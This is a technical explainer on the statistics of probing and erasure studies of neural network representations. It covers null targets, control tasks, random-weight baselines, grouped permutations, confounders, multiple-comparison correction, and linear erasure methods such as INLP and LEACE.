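# Null-target controls and multiple-comparison correction in probing and erasure studies of neural representations

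## What probing and erasure measure, and how they mislead

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation. In Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, the activation for one piece of text at one layer is a vector of 4,096 numbers. These numbers are unlabeled, and if the network represents that a noun is plural, or that a person was born in the 1920s, that information is usually spread across many of them.

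Probing and erasure are used to find out what information such vectors contain and what the network does with that information. In probing, a researcher trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict a feature of the input from the activations. In erasure, the researcher edits the activations so that a probe can no longer predict the feature, then checks whether the network does its task worse when it continues from the edited activations. Studies often run the two in sequence over dozens of features and several networks, which produces a long table of positive findings, some of which are false.

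### Reading a feature from an activation

Most probes are linear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the standard form:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $W$ holds the weights that the probe learns, and $b$ is a constant. For a feature with categories, such as part of speech, $g$ turns the weighted sums into probabilities, and the usual score is accuracy. For a feature that varies continuously, $g$ does nothing, the probe is an ordinary regression, and the usual score is

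$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average value of the feature. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and on new data a bad probe can fall below 0.

A linear probe needs to be scored on new data because it has one weight for every number in the activation, and with thousands of weights it can fit almost anything. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) fitted a probe with 4,096 weights to 8,000 prompts. If the target were random noise, a regression of that size would still reach an R² of about 0.5 on its training data, because it has about half as many weights as examples. On new inputs, its R² would be below zero. Researchers therefore leave some inputs out of the fitting and measure the probe's accuracy or R² on them, which is called the held-out score. A careful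 study splits its data into a training set for fitting the probe, a validation set for choices such as which layer to probe, and a test set for the reported score.

### Removing a feature from an activation

Erasure starts from the same geometry. For a single yes-or-no feature, the probe's weights form a vector $w$, which points in some direction in the space of activations. The probe's output depends only on how far an activation lies along that direction. To erase the feature, the researcher subtracts exactly that part:

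$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers, so it is a point on a plane. A probe for plural nouns has weights (1, 1), so it adds the two numbers. A plural noun at (5, 1) scores 6, and a singular noun at (2, 0) scores 2. Erasure moves each point along the (1, 1) direction until its two numbers sum to zero. The plural noun moves to (2, −2) and the singular noun to (1, −1), and the original probe now outputs 0 for both.

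Erasure can go wrong in two ways even in this two-dimensional example. First, the points still differ, because (2, −2) lies farther out than (1, −1) along the other diagonal. If plural nouns in general lie farther out, a newly trained probe will detect the feature again. Second, erasure also removes anything else the network encoded along the first diagonal, including information unrelated to plurals. Barez and colleagues warn that erasure can leave information behind and damage other concepts, and either problem makes the conclusion about the network less clear.

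After the edit, the remaining layers run with their weights unchanged. The erasure drop is the intact model's task score minus its score after erasure.

### Why a readable feature need not be a used one

A feature is encoded when a probe predicts it on held-out data better than the probe predicts meaningless stand-ins for it. A feature is used when erasing it harms the task more than comparable meaningless erasures do. (Not everyone draws the line here. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) would withhold the word "encoded" until someone has shown use.)

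Activations carry a good deal of information that no later layer needs, so a probe can decode information that the network doesn't use. Some of it is left over from earlier processing, and some merely correlates with something the network does need. The usual example is BERT, a language model. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found that a probe on BERT could mark the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer, but that erasing this information did not harm BERT's word prediction.

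In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the prompt tells the model to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many candidate features, and ranked the features in two ways: by closeness to the probe's direction, and by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to them. The top 16 features in each ranking had two in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

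The features on both lists had an advantage by construction, since the sensitivity ranking already selects features that change the answer. The margin also shrank when the team repeated the experiment over five random seeds, which gave 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. The middle figure is the most informative because it shows that features ranked high on the probe's list alone had some influence over the answer, though not much.

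A better probe would not show whether the network depends on a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that many different probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions. The accuracy does not show which of those directions, if any, affects the output. Probing only observes activations that the network produced anyway, so testing for dependence requires changing the activation and observing the output.

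Changing an activation along the wrong direction misleads too. Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people. To test the probe's direction, they replaced the part of one person's activation along it with the corresponding part from someone born in another decade, then checked which decade the model predicted. Their ordinary regression probe fitted the birth years closely, with an error of 0.067, where guessing the average would give 1. This error was measured on the data used for fitting, so it overstates the probe's accuracy. Yet the squared error between the model's prediction and the second person's decade was 13.7 with or without the replacement. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights fitted the birth years less closely, with an error of 0.25, but replacement along its direction reduced the squared error to 7.1.

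They attribute this to ordinary regression, which weights each independent direction of variation by its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. A direction along which activations hardly vary can therefore get a very large weight from a slight chance correlation. Earlier work had shown that Llama has a birth-year direction that affects its answers, so someone who tested only the first probe's direction could easily have wrongly concluded that the model does not use birth years.

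### The arithmetic of many tests

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals? (2026)* shows how large these studies have become. It examines three neural networks trained on EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up at the scalp. It covers 63 features that clinicians and neuroscientists defined by hand over decades, and five clinical tasks such as sleep staging and seizure detection. Each combination of feature, model and task is a cell, which gives 63 × 3 × 5 = 945 cells. The 63 cells for one model and one task form a panel, so there are 15 panels.

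Each cell holds the result of a yes-or-no test, and chance can produce a yes. The test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. For erasure, a sensible null hypothesis is that removing the feature hurts task performance no more than a meaningless edit of the same size would. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions are true. By custom, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as a finding. A false positive is a finding that occurs when the null hypothesis is true.

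Wasserstein and Lazar explain in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* that a p-value describes the data in relation to a hypothesis, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) add in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value may be small only because someone selected it for being small, a problem that bears directly on large audits.

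When a study tests many cells, some will usually look significant by chance. If every null hypothesis is true, the expected number of false positives is the number of tests times the threshold. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) illustrates this with 60 tests and 3 false findings. At a threshold of 0.05, the expected number is about 3 for one panel of 63 features and about 47 for all 945 cells. If the 63 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive in the panel would be 96%. Real features overlap, so false positives tend to cluster, with none in some panels and several in others, but the average stays the same.

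How much 47 false positives matter depends on the total number of findings. Suppose 800 of the 945 cells are true nulls and the test detects 100 of the 145 real effects. The study then reports about 140 findings, of which 40, more than a quarter, are false. Nothing in the table distinguishes those 40 from the rest. This is why Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed.

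### The dead salmon

Brain imaging researchers faced this problem earlier, and their standard cautionary example is a study of a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling.

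Functional MRI divides a brain into small blocks called voxels, and the analysis tests each voxel separately for a change in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. That threshold is fifty times stricter than the customary 0.05, but with so many tests, chance alone would still produce about 8 false positives on average. The excess probably arose because standard processing smooths the image, which makes neighbouring voxels share noise and pass together.

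The team then repeated the analysis with two corrections for the number of tests. One limited the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the scan, and the other limited the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Neither correction left any active voxels, even with the limit relaxed to 0.25.

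The common software packages included both corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In the journal version of the work, Bennett and colleagues found corrected results in 193 of 260 relevant articles that *NeuroImage* published in 2008, and in only 9 of 42 presentations at one conference poster session.

### Three errors and the steps that catch them

Correcting for multiple comparisons was enough in the dead salmon study, but it is not enough in a probing and erasure study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the salmon warning to neural networks and distinguishes missing corrections from a second fault, measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, as when a probe's success is treated as evidence that the network computes something. The paper's demonstration on a randomly initialised BERT contains both faults. A correction should remove the stray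 correlations, but not the probe's better-than-chance accuracy, which is not a statistical fluke.

One possible error is that the probe learned the target with little help from anything the network had computed. To check for this during probing, the researcher shuffles the feature's values among the inputs, or replaces them with random noise, and runs the same procedure on these null targets. The real feature counts as encoded only if the probe predicts it better than the null targets on held-out data.

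Erasure can mislead in two opposite ways. First, any edit to an activation can disrupt later layers, so erasing a feature the model doesn't use may still do damage and make the feature look used. To control for this, researchers use null erasers, which remove random directions or directions fitted to a null target, and compare the damage. Second, erasure may leave part of the feature in place, so a feature the model uses can look unused. To check for this, researchers train a new probe, called a residual probe, on the edited activations and test whether it can still read the feature.

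A clean erasure that causes no drop in performance does not prove that the model ignores the feature. Barez and colleagues note that a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. It helps to erase a positive control as well, a feature the model is known to need. If that causes no drop either, the test could not have detected whether the model uses a feature.

The remaining error is to report a result that stood out by chance among several hundred. Only the last steps of an audit guard against this. They compute a p-value for every cell, then apply a rule, most often the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, to decide how many results to accept as significant.

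None of these checks can replace another. If any edit to a layer lowers the model's accuracy by two points, all 63 features in the panel will show a real, repeatable drop, and a test against "no drop" will give 63 tiny p-values. The correction for multiple tests will properly pass all of them, but the null hypothesis is the wrong one. A study could also match every erasure with a good null eraser, test all 945 cells at 0.05 without correction, and still expect up to 47 of them to beat their controls by chance.

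## Testing whether a feature is encoded

Whether a feature counts as encoded depends on the choice of null targets. A probe can predict a feature's real values much better than shuffled ones and still do no better on a trained network than on one with random weights.

### How much noise a linear probe can fit

Suppose each activation has 200 numbers and the target is pure noise. An ordinary regression probe with 200 inputs and a constant, fitted to $n$ examples, has an expected training R² of

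$$E\left[R^2_{\text{train}}\right] = \frac{200}{n-1}$$

Subtracting the average from the $n$ target values leaves a vector that can point anywhere in $n-1$ dimensions. The probe can reproduce whatever part of that vector lies in the 200 dimensions its inputs span. If the targets are random, that part averages $200/(n-1)$ of the vector's squared length, which is the probe's expected R² on the examples it was fitted to. The expected R² is 0.20 with 1,000 examples and 0.50 with 401, and with 201 the probe fits the noise perfectly.

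On new data, the weights fitted to the noise only add error. If the inputs are Gaussian, the expected squared error is about $n/(n-200)$ times the variance of the noise, so the held-out R² is near −0.25 at $n$ = 1,000 and near −1 at $n$ = 401. Most audits use ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so pulls the predictions towards the average. A strong penalty raises the held-out R² to about zero, and it goes higher only by chance.

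### Shuffled and Gaussian targets

Held-out scoring accounts for ordinary overfitting. Null targets are still useful because the choices researchers make during a study can select a score that is high by chance.

To build a shuffled target, the researcher permutes the feature's values across inputs and leaves the activations unchanged. This breaks the link between the values and the activations but preserves the values' distribution, including outliers and ties. If the feature has several columns, each row moves as a unit, which also preserves the correlations between columns. A Gaussian target replaces the values with draws from a standard normal distribution and keeps only the number of columns. If the two nulls score differently, the likely cause is the shape of the feature's distribution, such as a few extreme values that dominate R².

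The null target has to go through every step that the real one did. A researcher who tries four penalties at each of twelve layers and keeps the best validation score has taken the highest of 48 numbers, which may well be above zero even for noise. The null target's score should therefore also be the best of 48. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a way to detect whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions in training, refits the probe at each layer and selects the best layer again for every permutation of the labels. This takes little compute with linear regression because the held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, a shortcut that logistic probes don't allow. According to the paper, 1,000 permutations over 24 layers and two sets of 1,000 texts take seconds on a laptop.

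Shuffling also exposes some bugs. If a researcher accidentally evaluates the 200-input probe on its 1,000 training rows, its score on the shuffled target will be near 0.20 instead of near zero.

A rule that the feature must "beat the shuffled control" can nevertheless have no effect. Suppose a study clips R² at zero, so that negative values become 0, and, like *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*, calls a feature encoded only if its score reaches 0.04 and exceeds both null scores by 0.01. With $s$ for the feature's clipped score and $c$ for the higher of the two clipped null scores, the rule is

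$$s \geq 0.04 \quad \text{and} \quad s - c \geq 0.01$$

A null target with an R² of −0.25 is treated as $c = 0$. The second condition then requires $s \geq 0.01$, which the first already guarantees. The comparison can reject a feature that meets the first condition only when $c$ is above 0.03. Noise rarely raises $c$ that high unless the held-out set is small or the search over layers and penalties is wide, so the result usually depends only on the fixed threshold of 0.04.

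It helps to draw the null target many times and require the feature's score to exceed nearly all of the null scores, which is how a permutation p-value works. The threshold then depends on how widely chance scores spread in that particular dataset, and it rises when the held-out set is small. Removing the clipping would not help, because subtracting a null score of −0.25 makes the margin even easier to reach.

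### Control tasks and selectivity

A shuffled target gives every example its own random value, so nothing the probe memorises in training can help it on the test set. Memorising does help a part-of-speech probe, because the same words recur in real text. The probe can label most of them correctly by memorising each word's usual tag, such as determiner for "the", without using anything the network computed about the sentence.

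Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a null target for this case. They gave each distinct word in the vocabulary one random part-of-speech tag, drawn with the frequencies of the real tags, and applied it to every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout the corpus. A probe can predict such labels in new sentences only if it recognises the word and has memorised its tag. The best possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus whatever guessing yields on the rest. They defined selectivity as

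$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

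The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but memorised far more on the control task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to regularise probes, didn't reduce the memorising, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did. On a harder task, finding each word's grammatical parent, the probe with one large hidden layer scored slightly higher on the random control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

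Ranking layers by selectivity also gave a different result from ranking them by accuracy. A linear probe predicted part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to decode there.

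Selectivity is still a standard baseline. Barez and colleagues present it in their 2026 survey, though they describe a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs. A plain shuffle of the tags also fits that description. On shuffled tags, the linear probe should do about as well as always guessing the most common tag, which is far below 71.2%, so its selectivity would look much better than 26.

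### Whether selectivity punishes good probes

The main objection came a year later. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the tag $T$:

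$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known. No probe can have an expected prediction loss below $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, a representation encoding a task is no different from a probe having learned the task from it. They also point out that the ideal model for a control task is a lookup table. Selecting probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

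The objection is right about mutual information, but mutual information is a poor definition of "encoded". Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove that if a model gives different sentences different activations, those activations hold exactly as much information about syntax as the raw text does. BERT almost certainly meets this condition, and so do most networks with random weights. By that standard, nearly every feature of the input is encoded nearly everywhere, and an audit could not find otherwise.

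They don't give up on baselines either. They replace selectivity with a quantity they call gain, the information in the activation minus the information in a version of it stripped of context, which leaves only the word. In English, uncertainty about the tag starts at 3.61 bits. BERT's activations leave 0.23 bits and fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, leaves 0.39. The gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. Over eleven languages, the estimated gain was positive in only five. (A true gain cannot be negative, so the negative estimates reflect imperfect probes.)

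What they found missing was a measure of how easily a probe can extract a feature. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, supply one. They imagine a sender who has the labels and a receiver who has only the activations, and count the bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. In the simpler of their two versions, the sender transmits a first small block of labels without any model. Both sides train a probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

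$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \, \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)}$$

$K$ is the number of possible labels, $B_1$ to $B_m$ are the blocks, and $|B_1|$ is the size of the first. The probe trained on all blocks before block $j$ assigns probability $q_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)$ to the correct label $y_i$ of activation $h_i$, and the lower that probability, the more bits it takes to encode the label. If a simple rule links activations to labels, the probe learns it from a few examples and the later blocks need few bits, but if the probe has to memorise a label for every word, each new word needs many bits.

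On ELMo's embedding layer, a large nonlinear probe was more accurate on the control tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But the description length was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the control tags. One layer up, the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embedding layer. Eight were more accurate on the control task, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real task. An expressive probe is therefore acceptable if the study measures the probe's effort, here through description length, as well as its final accuracy.

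A further problem is that low selectivity can come from the activations as much as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the model. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its real score, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot contain the control labels because they are random. But the labels depend only on the word, which activations usually identify quite well.

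A linear probe avoids most of this dispute when the audit will later use linear erasure. Linear erasure removes only information that a linear model can decode, and a linear probe tests for that information.

### Networks with random weights

A different kind of null keeps the real feature but replaces the trained network with one that has the same architecture and random weights. The researcher runs the same inputs through this network and trains the same probe on its activations. If the probe does equally well, training the network did not create the information the probe uses.

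A network with random weights is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because its layers scramble their input without deleting it. Each word still gets its own vector, and the average of the vectors in a film review still depends on which words the review contains, so a linear probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. The experiment averaged the activations over each sentence and split each layer's averages into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Components in various layers correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05 before correction. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation, which tests each sentence on a probe trained without it.

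An appendix formally tests the comparison by setting the trained network's probe score against scores from 100 randomised copies. With 1,000 IMDb sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. No layer's score was statistically distinguishable from those of the randomised copies, although the later layers showed a growing advantage. For part of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers scored significantly above the randomised copies, and the effects were much smaller than against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

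The third test examined whether the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, encode the latitude and longitude of named places. This time the randomised copies kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Those embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Random layers on top of them lowered the R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The 100 and 25 figures come from different layers, so they aren't a strict before-and-after comparison, but most of the apparent encoding of location was already in the embeddings.

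The layers can still contain the information. The paper notes that much part-of-speech information is already present in the word embeddings and survives random layers. Beating a shuffled target shows that a probe can read the feature from the activations, while beating a randomised network supports the stronger claim that training made the feature more readable. A feature that fails the second comparison is still worth erasing, because a network can use a feature that it only passes along from its input.

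The choice of which weights to randomise also determines what the null tests. Randomising all of them tests the whole of training, while keeping the trained embeddings tests only the layers above them. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible null, but these are useless for linear probes. Ordinary and ridge regression make the same predictions from rotated activations, so the null score would always equal the real one.

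Random networks and control tasks complement each other. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was nearly as accurate on an untrained network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the untrained network (20.6 versus 31.4). This suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network.

### Data that come in groups

Shuffling can also remove structure that the null should keep. Suppose a study has 100 stretches of EEG from each of 20 people, half of whom have depression, and probes a network's activations for the diagnosis. If recordings of the same person are in both the training and test sets, the probe can learn to identify people and match them to their diagnoses, and it may score close to 100%. Shuffling the labels recording by recording gives each person a random mixture of labels, which no probe can predict, so the null score is about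 50%. The real score can therefore be far above the null score even if the activations contain nothing about depression.

The shuffle should instead reassign diagnoses by person, so that all 100 recordings of one person share a label. Recognising people then helps the probe as much with the null labels as with the real ones, and the difference disappears. This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with people in place of words.

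Careful studies prevent that recall by putting all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. They still have to shuffle the labels by person rather than by recording. Recordings of one person resemble each other, so a probe that hasn't learned to detect depression will tend to get all of a person's recordings right or all of them wrong. With ten people in the test set, its accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of up to about 16 percentage points. Shuffling the labels of 1,000 recordings separately would give a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, making a chance accuracy of 70% look like overwhelming evidence.

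*Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) examines false positives in PERMANOVA, a permutation test that biologists use to compare groups of samples. When the variable of interest was constant within each block of related samples, both the unadjusted test and a version that included the subject as an extra variable produced too many false positives. Permuting between blocks gave correct p-values and could still detect real effects.

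When the feature varies within a group, the shuffle should stay inside the group. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents treat people differently by demographic group, using matched sets that each contain six variants of one profile. Permuting the group labels within each set keeps differences in profile quality out of the comparison, whereas a global shuffle would break the matching. The paper also notes that the test always returns p = 1 if the statistic depends only on each set's highest and lowest scores, because reordering scores within a set changes neither.

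*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) needed both kinds of control. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers patch it in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. All 50 of its main probes beat the within-position shuffle, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone cannot explain these margins, because the shuffle only moves labels between states at the same position.

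### Confounders that shuffling leaves in place

Each of these controls covers only the shortcut it imitates. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked language models causal questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In each of eight models, a linear probe recovered the answer supported by the premises on at least 97% of 80 such items. The models' own Yes or No answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time.

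The control task assigned each cause-effect pair a fixed random label, using 20 random seeds. Control accuracy averaged 64% to 69%, above chance because some pairs occurred in both training and test data. Selectivity was between 30 and 36 points, so the probe wasn't just recalling pairs.

The probe could still have been detecting the form of the question. The real label changes between "does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?", but the control gives both versions the same label, so it cannot reveal whether a probe only tells the two versions apart. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with question format. They base their claim on further prompts that separate direct causes from correlations and common causes. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe classified all of these correctly, but when they left two closely matched families of prompts out of its training, its accuracy on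 one family fell to 8%. Probes trained on one phrasing of the original questions also did worse on other phrasings, averaging 67%, compared with at least 95% on their own.

A correlated feature in the text causes the same trouble, and *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why accuracy cannot reveal it. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if not, and let $N$ be 1 if it praises the food and 0 if not. One probe outputs $T$ and another outputs $T + 0.5N$. The second gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the rest, so both probes separate the two classes perfectly. Only the second probe's output changes with praise for the food. Both probes would also score higher on the real target than on any shuffled one, because shuffling breaks the target's link to food as well as to service.

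Klein tested how closely real probes behave like the second one. For each of four target-nuisance pairs and two language models, Klein fitted 70 linear probes that differed in layer and fitting method. In the training samples, target and nuisance agreed 90% of the time. Klein then measured how much each probe's score changed between paired texts that differed only in the nuisance, as a fraction of the score gap between the two target classes.

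In the restaurant reviews, among probes statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC, changing only what the review said about the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap on Qwen2.5-7B and by 25% to 63% on Gemma-2-9B. For 65 equally accurate probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses, swapping the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% on Qwen. The presence of negation in product reviews moved the score by 12% or less on both models. More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to the nuisance. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the setting.

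The systematic shift came mostly from the probe's training data. First-person wording has no natural connection with sentiment in product reviews. But when Klein sampled the reviews so that the two agreed 90% of the time, probes picked up first-person wording more strongly than negation, which occurs more often in negative reviews. With uncorrelated samples, the shift nearly vanished except in the restaurant reviews, where up to 28% of it remained on Qwen.

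A researcher who can name a likely confounder should sample the training data to break its correlation with the target feature, or at least check the probe on examples where the two features disagree. Klein chose probes by their performance on such examples and included candidates with the nuisance direction projected out. On Qwen, this cut the effect of gender on the occupation score from 22% to 3% of the gap and lowered AUROC by 0.002. *Excess Separability* counts only the accuracy that a probe adds beyond a classifier given the nuisance variables alone.

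Klein's percentages are rough because they rely on two language models to judge whether each edit changed only the nuisance. Their judgments often differed, and they accepted just 41% of the restaurant edits. A more basic limit is that all these remedies need labels for the confounder, and nobody can label one they haven't thought of. A missed confounder also affects the next step of an audit, since an eraser fitted to a "service" label that partly tracks food will remove some of the food information too.

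## Erasing the feature and checking that it is gone

Once a feature counts as encoded, the audit removes it from the activations and reruns the network. Deleting only the direction a probe found is usually not enough, because the rest of the activation often contains the same information. More thorough erasure methods use the covariance between the activations and the feature, and a residual probe then tests whether the feature can still be decoded.

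### Deleting probe directions

The simplest eraser subtracts the part of each activation that lies along one probe's weights. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-coordinate example where this fails. Let the feature $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the activation contain two copies of it, so that $h = (y, y)$. A probe needs only one copy, so it may use only the first coordinate. Deleting that direction then turns $(y, y)$ into $(0, y)$. The old probe now always outputs zero, but a new probe can read $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate.

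The effect on the task depends on which copy the later layers use. If they use the first coordinate, the network fails although the feature is still there. If they use the second, the network works as before although it depends entirely on $y$. Neither result shows whether the network needs the feature.

When the activation is $(y, y)$, both coordinates covary equally with $y$, so the covariance between activation and feature points along $(1, 1)$. Deleting that direction turns the activation into $(0, 0)$, so no probe can recover $y$ from it.

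Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deletes a probe's direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. In the example, this takes two rounds. With real activations it can take dozens, and each round may also remove other information the network needs.

### When linear prediction fails

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear prediction of a feature fails if and only if every number in the activation has zero covariance with every column of the feature. (A categorical feature has one 0-or-1 column per category.) These covariances form the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{hy}$, so an eraser must make this matrix zero to prevent linear prediction. Prediction fails in the sense that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as squared error or the cross-entropy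 loss of a logistic probe.

For a feature with categories, zero cross-covariance means that every category has the same mean activation, so a linear predictor's average output is also the same for every category. Replacing the outputs within each category with their average never raises a convex loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as any linear predictor. If an activation coordinate has nonzero covariance with the feature, a linear probe can improve on the best constant guess by giving that coordinate a small weight of the right sign. For a continuous feature, the result covers only squared-error regression.

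A linear edit replaces $h$ with $Ah + b$, and its effect on the cross-covariance is simple:

$$\text{Cov}(Ah + b,\, y) = A\,\Sigma_{hy}$$

The edit therefore succeeds if and only if $A$ sends every column of $\Sigma_{hy}$ to zero. The most direct way to do this is to subtract from each vector its perpendicular projection onto the space those columns span. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, then $A = I - UU^{\top}$. Because $UU^{\top}$ leaves $\Sigma_{hy}$ unchanged, $A\Sigma_{hy} = \Sigma_{hy} - \Sigma_{hy} = 0$.

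Mean projection is the same eraser for a feature with two categories. It removes the direction between the two category means, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. If a share $p$ of the inputs belongs to category 1, the covariance between the representation and the 0/1 category label is $p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, which points in that direction.

Removing a yes-or-no feature or a single numerical feature requires deleting one direction, and removing a feature with $K$ categories requires deleting at most $K - 1$. INLP deletes far more directions because a probe's weights rarely point along the covariance between the representation and the feature. Each round removes only part of that covariance, so INLP succeeds only once the deleted directions together contain all of it.

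### LEACE and the size of the edit

The condition $A\Sigma_{hy} = 0$ fixes which directions the edit must flatten but leaves a choice about where each activation ends up. A perpendicular projection moves a single activation as little as possible onto the flattened space, but it ignores the correlations between coordinates across the data. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses them to make the smallest average edit of any linear eraser that meets the condition:

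$$\tilde{h} = h - \Sigma_{hh}^{1/2}\, P\, \Sigma_{hh}^{-1/2}\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation, $\Sigma_{hh}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $\Sigma_{hh}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{hy}$. If the activations don't vary in some direction, a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse. From right to left, the formula centres the activation and whitens it, which rescales the data to vary equally in every direction. It then picks out the part that covaries with the feature, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original activation.

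For a feature with one column, the formula reduces to something more familiar. Let $c = \Sigma_{hy}$, and let $w = \Sigma_{hh}^{-1}c$, which are the weights of an ordinary regression probe. Then

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w^{\top}(h - \mu)}{w^{\top}c}\; c$$

LEACE uses the probe to estimate how much of the feature an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the covariance direction.

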